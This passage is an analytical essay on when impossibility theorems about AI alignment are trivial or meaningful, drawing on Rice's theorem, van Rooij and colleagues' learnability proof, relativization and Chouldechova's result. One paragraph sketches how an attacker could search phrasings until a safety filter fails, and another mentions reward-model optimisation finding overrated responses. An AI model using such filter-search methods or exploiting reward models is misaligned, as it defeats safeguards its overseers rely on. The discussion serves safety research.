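An impossibility result may be trivial because it restates an old theorem in new terms. Readers can check by putting the original terms back and seeing what the result adds. Gumbau Mezquita defines an "alignment property" as any set of functions that programs can compute, so "returns 7 when given 3" counts as one. His first result about alignment is therefore Rice's theorem under another name. He credits Rice, and the restatement may help readers who don't know the theorem, but it uses nothing specific to alignment.

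An impossibility result may be trivial because one of its assumptions restates the conclusion. We can check for this by asking how anyone could come to accept the assumption without already accepting the conclusion. Agarwal's Assumption 2, once corrected, fails this check because it is nearly the same as the conclusion that tests can't separate aligned systems from misaligned ones.

The witness may never occur in practice. To check this, one can describe it concretely and ask who would build it or come across it. For example, nobody who wants to add two numbers would write a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine.

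Finally, an impossibility result may be trivial if it disappears when we allow the system to answer "don't know" or make a few mistakes. We can test for this by weakening the requirement slightly and trying the proof again. The diagonal proof that language models must hallucinate fails this test, because Suzuki and colleagues showed that a model can make infinitely many errors and still have a negligible probability of error.

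### Replacing human-like AI with image recognition

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, parodies arguments that machines can never be more intelligent than humans by replacing intelligence with size. It claims to give at least seven arguments that machines can never be larger than humans.

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues announced a proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning it would take an impossibly long time. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof doesn't establish this.

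Van Rooij and colleagues consider a learner that receives examples of situations, each paired with what a person did. It has to find a reasonably short program that chooses a suitable behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. They argue that such a learner could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the examples are strings of bits, each paired with a 0 or a 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. Other researchers had already shown that this problem is intractable, so the learner would be impossible.

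The proof gives the learner examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble anything people do, because the proof requires only that some program can generate them in polynomial time. It therefore doesn't rule out a learner that fails on these examples but handles human behaviour well.

Guerzhoy points out that the proof's mathematics would not change if we replaced human-like AI with recognizing the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to recognize these images is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. Someone might reply that the task is intractable in theory and that engineers succeeded anyway, so Guerzhoy also suggests an easier task that is certainly tractable, separating images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

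The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate, but computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. One such pattern is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has shown patterns like this occur naturally in human behaviour.

People can deliberately produce unpredictable outputs, for example by encrypting messages by hand with a secret key that isn't in the training data. Guerzhoy accepts that no learner could predict these messages, but doesn't consider this a natural or interesting problem. To repair the proof with such examples, someone would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters in itself.

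A repaired proof would also need a precise definition of "human-like". It would probably have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. For example, the structure of convolutional neural networks suits natural images, so these networks can learn to classify such images even though no method can learn every pattern. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that human behaviour is unlearnable, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable.

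If the replacement leads to a false conclusion, as with image brightness, the proof is wrong or doesn't support the paper's interpretation of it. If it leads to a true conclusion, as with Alice, the theorem may be correct, but it gives no reason to worry about AI systems more than about people.

### Relativization

Computer scientists use a similar test for attempts to settle the P versus NP question. P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP consists of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in polynomial time. For example, a computer can quickly check whether particular truth values make a long logical formula true, but nobody knows a method that can quickly determine, for any given formula, whether such values exist. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

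In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P and NP are different. Aaronson responded with a list of warning signs, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*. The first is that the author can't immediately explain why the proof fails for similar problems that are known to be easy. For example, 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met together, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. 2SAT is the same problem with two statements per condition, and computers can solve it quickly. An argument that 3SAT is hard must be wrong if it works equally well for 2SAT. Aaronson was "pretty sure" that this check had refuted every attempt he had seen.

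*Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) establishes a limit on a class of arguments. It considers programs that all have access to the same oracle, a device that answers one kind of question in a single step. The paper constructs one oracle that makes P and NP the same and another that makes them different.

The oracle that makes solving and checking equally powerful can solve any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. With this oracle, programs of both kinds can handle exactly those problems.

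The oracle that makes P and NP different has a secret set of binary strings and reveals only whether a particular string is in the set. The problem is to decide whether the set contains any string of length n. Checking a proposed string takes one query, but a program without a proposal may have to query all 2^n strings.

Baker and colleagues go through all polynomial-time programs and choose the set so that each program is wrong at least once about whether the set contains a string of a given length. Suppose a program takes at most n² steps. For n = 20, it can check at most 400 of the 1,048,576 strings of that length. If it outputs "yes", they put no string of that length in the set. If it outputs "no", they add one that it didn't check. This is a diagonal argument because they build a case to contradict each program.

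A proof relativizes if it remains valid when every program has access to the same oracle. P and NP are the same with some oracles and different with others, so no relativizing proof can show whether they are the same without an oracle. Ordinary diagonal proofs relativize because they run a program and reverse its answer without considering how the program reached it. Baker and colleagues concluded that such methods are unlikely to settle the question.

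An oracle result limits which methods of proof can work, but it can be misleading about what is true. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, gives an example from interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In the 1980s, Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle with which some statements that a certain kind of problem has no solution lack an interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without the oracle. In 1989 Fortnow and three colleagues proved the opposite, using a method that doesn't relativize. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, later identified another barrier to proof by using algebra to extend the idea of an oracle.

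The undecidability proofs about AI safety also relativize, meaning that they still hold if all programs share an oracle. Even with the oracle, no program can decide for every program whether it will halt, so Nayebi's overseer gains nothing from answers that the agents can also consult. These proofs treat an AI system as an arbitrary program, so they can't depend on how developers train or use the system.

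The comparison with P versus NP is only an analogy, though. A relativizing proof can't settle P versus NP because different oracles give different answers. For the halting problem, every oracle gives the same answer, so relativizing isn't a defect in Turing's proof. To show that a general argument about AI fails, we need a case that fits the argument but makes its conclusion false, such as Guerzhoy's brightness task.

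A replacement can also be unfair. Fortnow discusses a theorem about making a program run faster by any constant factor, and its proof packs several symbols into one. The theorem fails if programs must write their questions to an oracle one symbol at a time, but holds again if they can pack the questions too. Similarly, a theorem about systems that can run any program isn't undermined if its proof fails for a pocket calculator, which doesn't meet that condition.

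### When the signs mislead

Chouldechova's identity about error rates changed the debate about COMPAS, even though it seems to show two of the five signs. Its conclusion is already contained in a few definitions, from which it follows in about two lines, and it isn't specific to its subject, since it applies equally well to spam filters and medical tests. It mattered because few people had realized that the two sides' measures of fairness could conflict.

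A short proof can be important if people who accept its assumptions haven't noticed what follows from them. The generality of Chouldechova's result isn't a problem, because its conclusion doesn't depend on criminal defendants being special. Generality is a problem only when someone uses a general theorem to argue that AI systems differ from other programs or from people.

An impossibility result can matter even if its counterexamples are rare, because someone may be looking for them. Suppose a safety filter fails for one in a billion possible phrasings of a harmful request. Ordinary users may never find one by accident, but an attacker who tries 1,000 random phrasings a second can expect to find one in about 12 days. Attackers can often search faster by starting from phrasings that nearly worked. Some diagonal proofs even show how to construct a counterexample, because anyone who has a checker's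 code can write a short program that the checker gets wrong.

Even when no one intends harm, training a language model to get high scores from a reward model also finds responses that the reward model rates too highly, and these can include errors that a random sample would miss. Whether a witness is too rare to matter therefore depends on how the cases arise as well as how many there are.

A worst-case theorem can also refute a guarantee that is supposed to hold in every case. The adding program is enough to refute Melo and colleagues' claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, even though nobody would write such a program for practical use. Similarly, the proof by van Rooij and colleagues would refute a company's claim to have an efficient method for learning any pattern a fast program can generate.

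A proof that learning patterns is hard in general doesn't show that a particular pattern is hard to learn. Guerzhoy compares this mistake to assuming that a particular logical formula is hard to solve because no fast method is known for all formulas, when many individual formulas are easy. The same theorem can therefore refute a claim about all patterns without bearing on a claim about a particular one.

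### Whether general theorems can guide research

Brcic and Yampolskiy describe impossibility theorems as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for people who work on AI safety. A forum post criticized the theorems in their survey as too general, such as the theorem that nobody can formally verify all mathematical proofs. Its author wanted impossibility results for simple simulated environments that don't just follow from the general theorems. One reply was that researchers haven't yet formalized what they need to prove, so the conclusions of existing theorems may have no connection to the real world.

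In another online discussion, one participant expected any proof that alignment is impossible to resemble Turing's proof about halting. Another replied, much as CSER did to Alfonseca and colleagues, that people need only one aligned AI system. A relevant theorem would have to show that nobody can prove *any* system aligned, and the second participant knew of no such result. A developer who was 99.9 per cent sure that a system was safe might go ahead despite such a theorem.

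The first participant then suggested that the problem might lie in the AI system itself, since perhaps no program that can understand and change its own code can be guaranteed to keep fixed values. The second participant described a program that changes its own code, changes it back and repeats this forever, while provably staying within strict limits. The first participant replied that one easy case doesn't disprove a general theorem, just as recognizing that some programs halt doesn't disprove Turing's theorem on the halting problem.

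The easy case, a self-modifying program that does have a guarantee, is compatible with a theorem that no method works for every self-modifying program. But it refutes the stronger claim that no self-modifying program can have such a guarantee, and the argument that alignment is impossible needs a claim of that strength. One could still argue that every *useful* self-modifying system lacks a guarantee, but that would require a precise account of what makes a system useful.

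The forum question *Are there any impossibility theorems for strong and safe AI* is more hopeful about what impossibility theorems could do. It suggests using them to evaluate safety proposals by checking which assumption each proposal breaks. It also sketches a possible theorem. People want AI systems that can do complex things from simple instructions, so the systems must have a lot of flexibility in how they act. There may be only a few reliable ways to pursue complex goals, such as maximizing expected utility. Systems that work this way might use their flexibility dangerously, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

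This is only an outline, and each step would need a precise statement and a proof. But Thornley's shutdown theorem already works as hoped, since it is clear how his own proposal, an agent with incomplete preferences, escapes it. Rice's theorem can be used the same way, since proof-carrying code avoids it by rejecting some safe programs.

More specific theorems may be hard to find. One commenter expects few because neural networks are messy and can represent many kinds of behaviour. This makes it difficult to prove that a network is safe or to prove what it can't do.

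Another commenter pointed out that a pedestrian can jump in front of a car when it is too close to stop, so no car can guarantee that it will never hit anyone. That conclusion is of little use to an engineer, but the stopping distances behind it are useful. Once the brakes take effect, a car that decelerates at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 30 km/h. A town can use these figures to set a speed limit near a school, even though no limit above zero prevents every accident.
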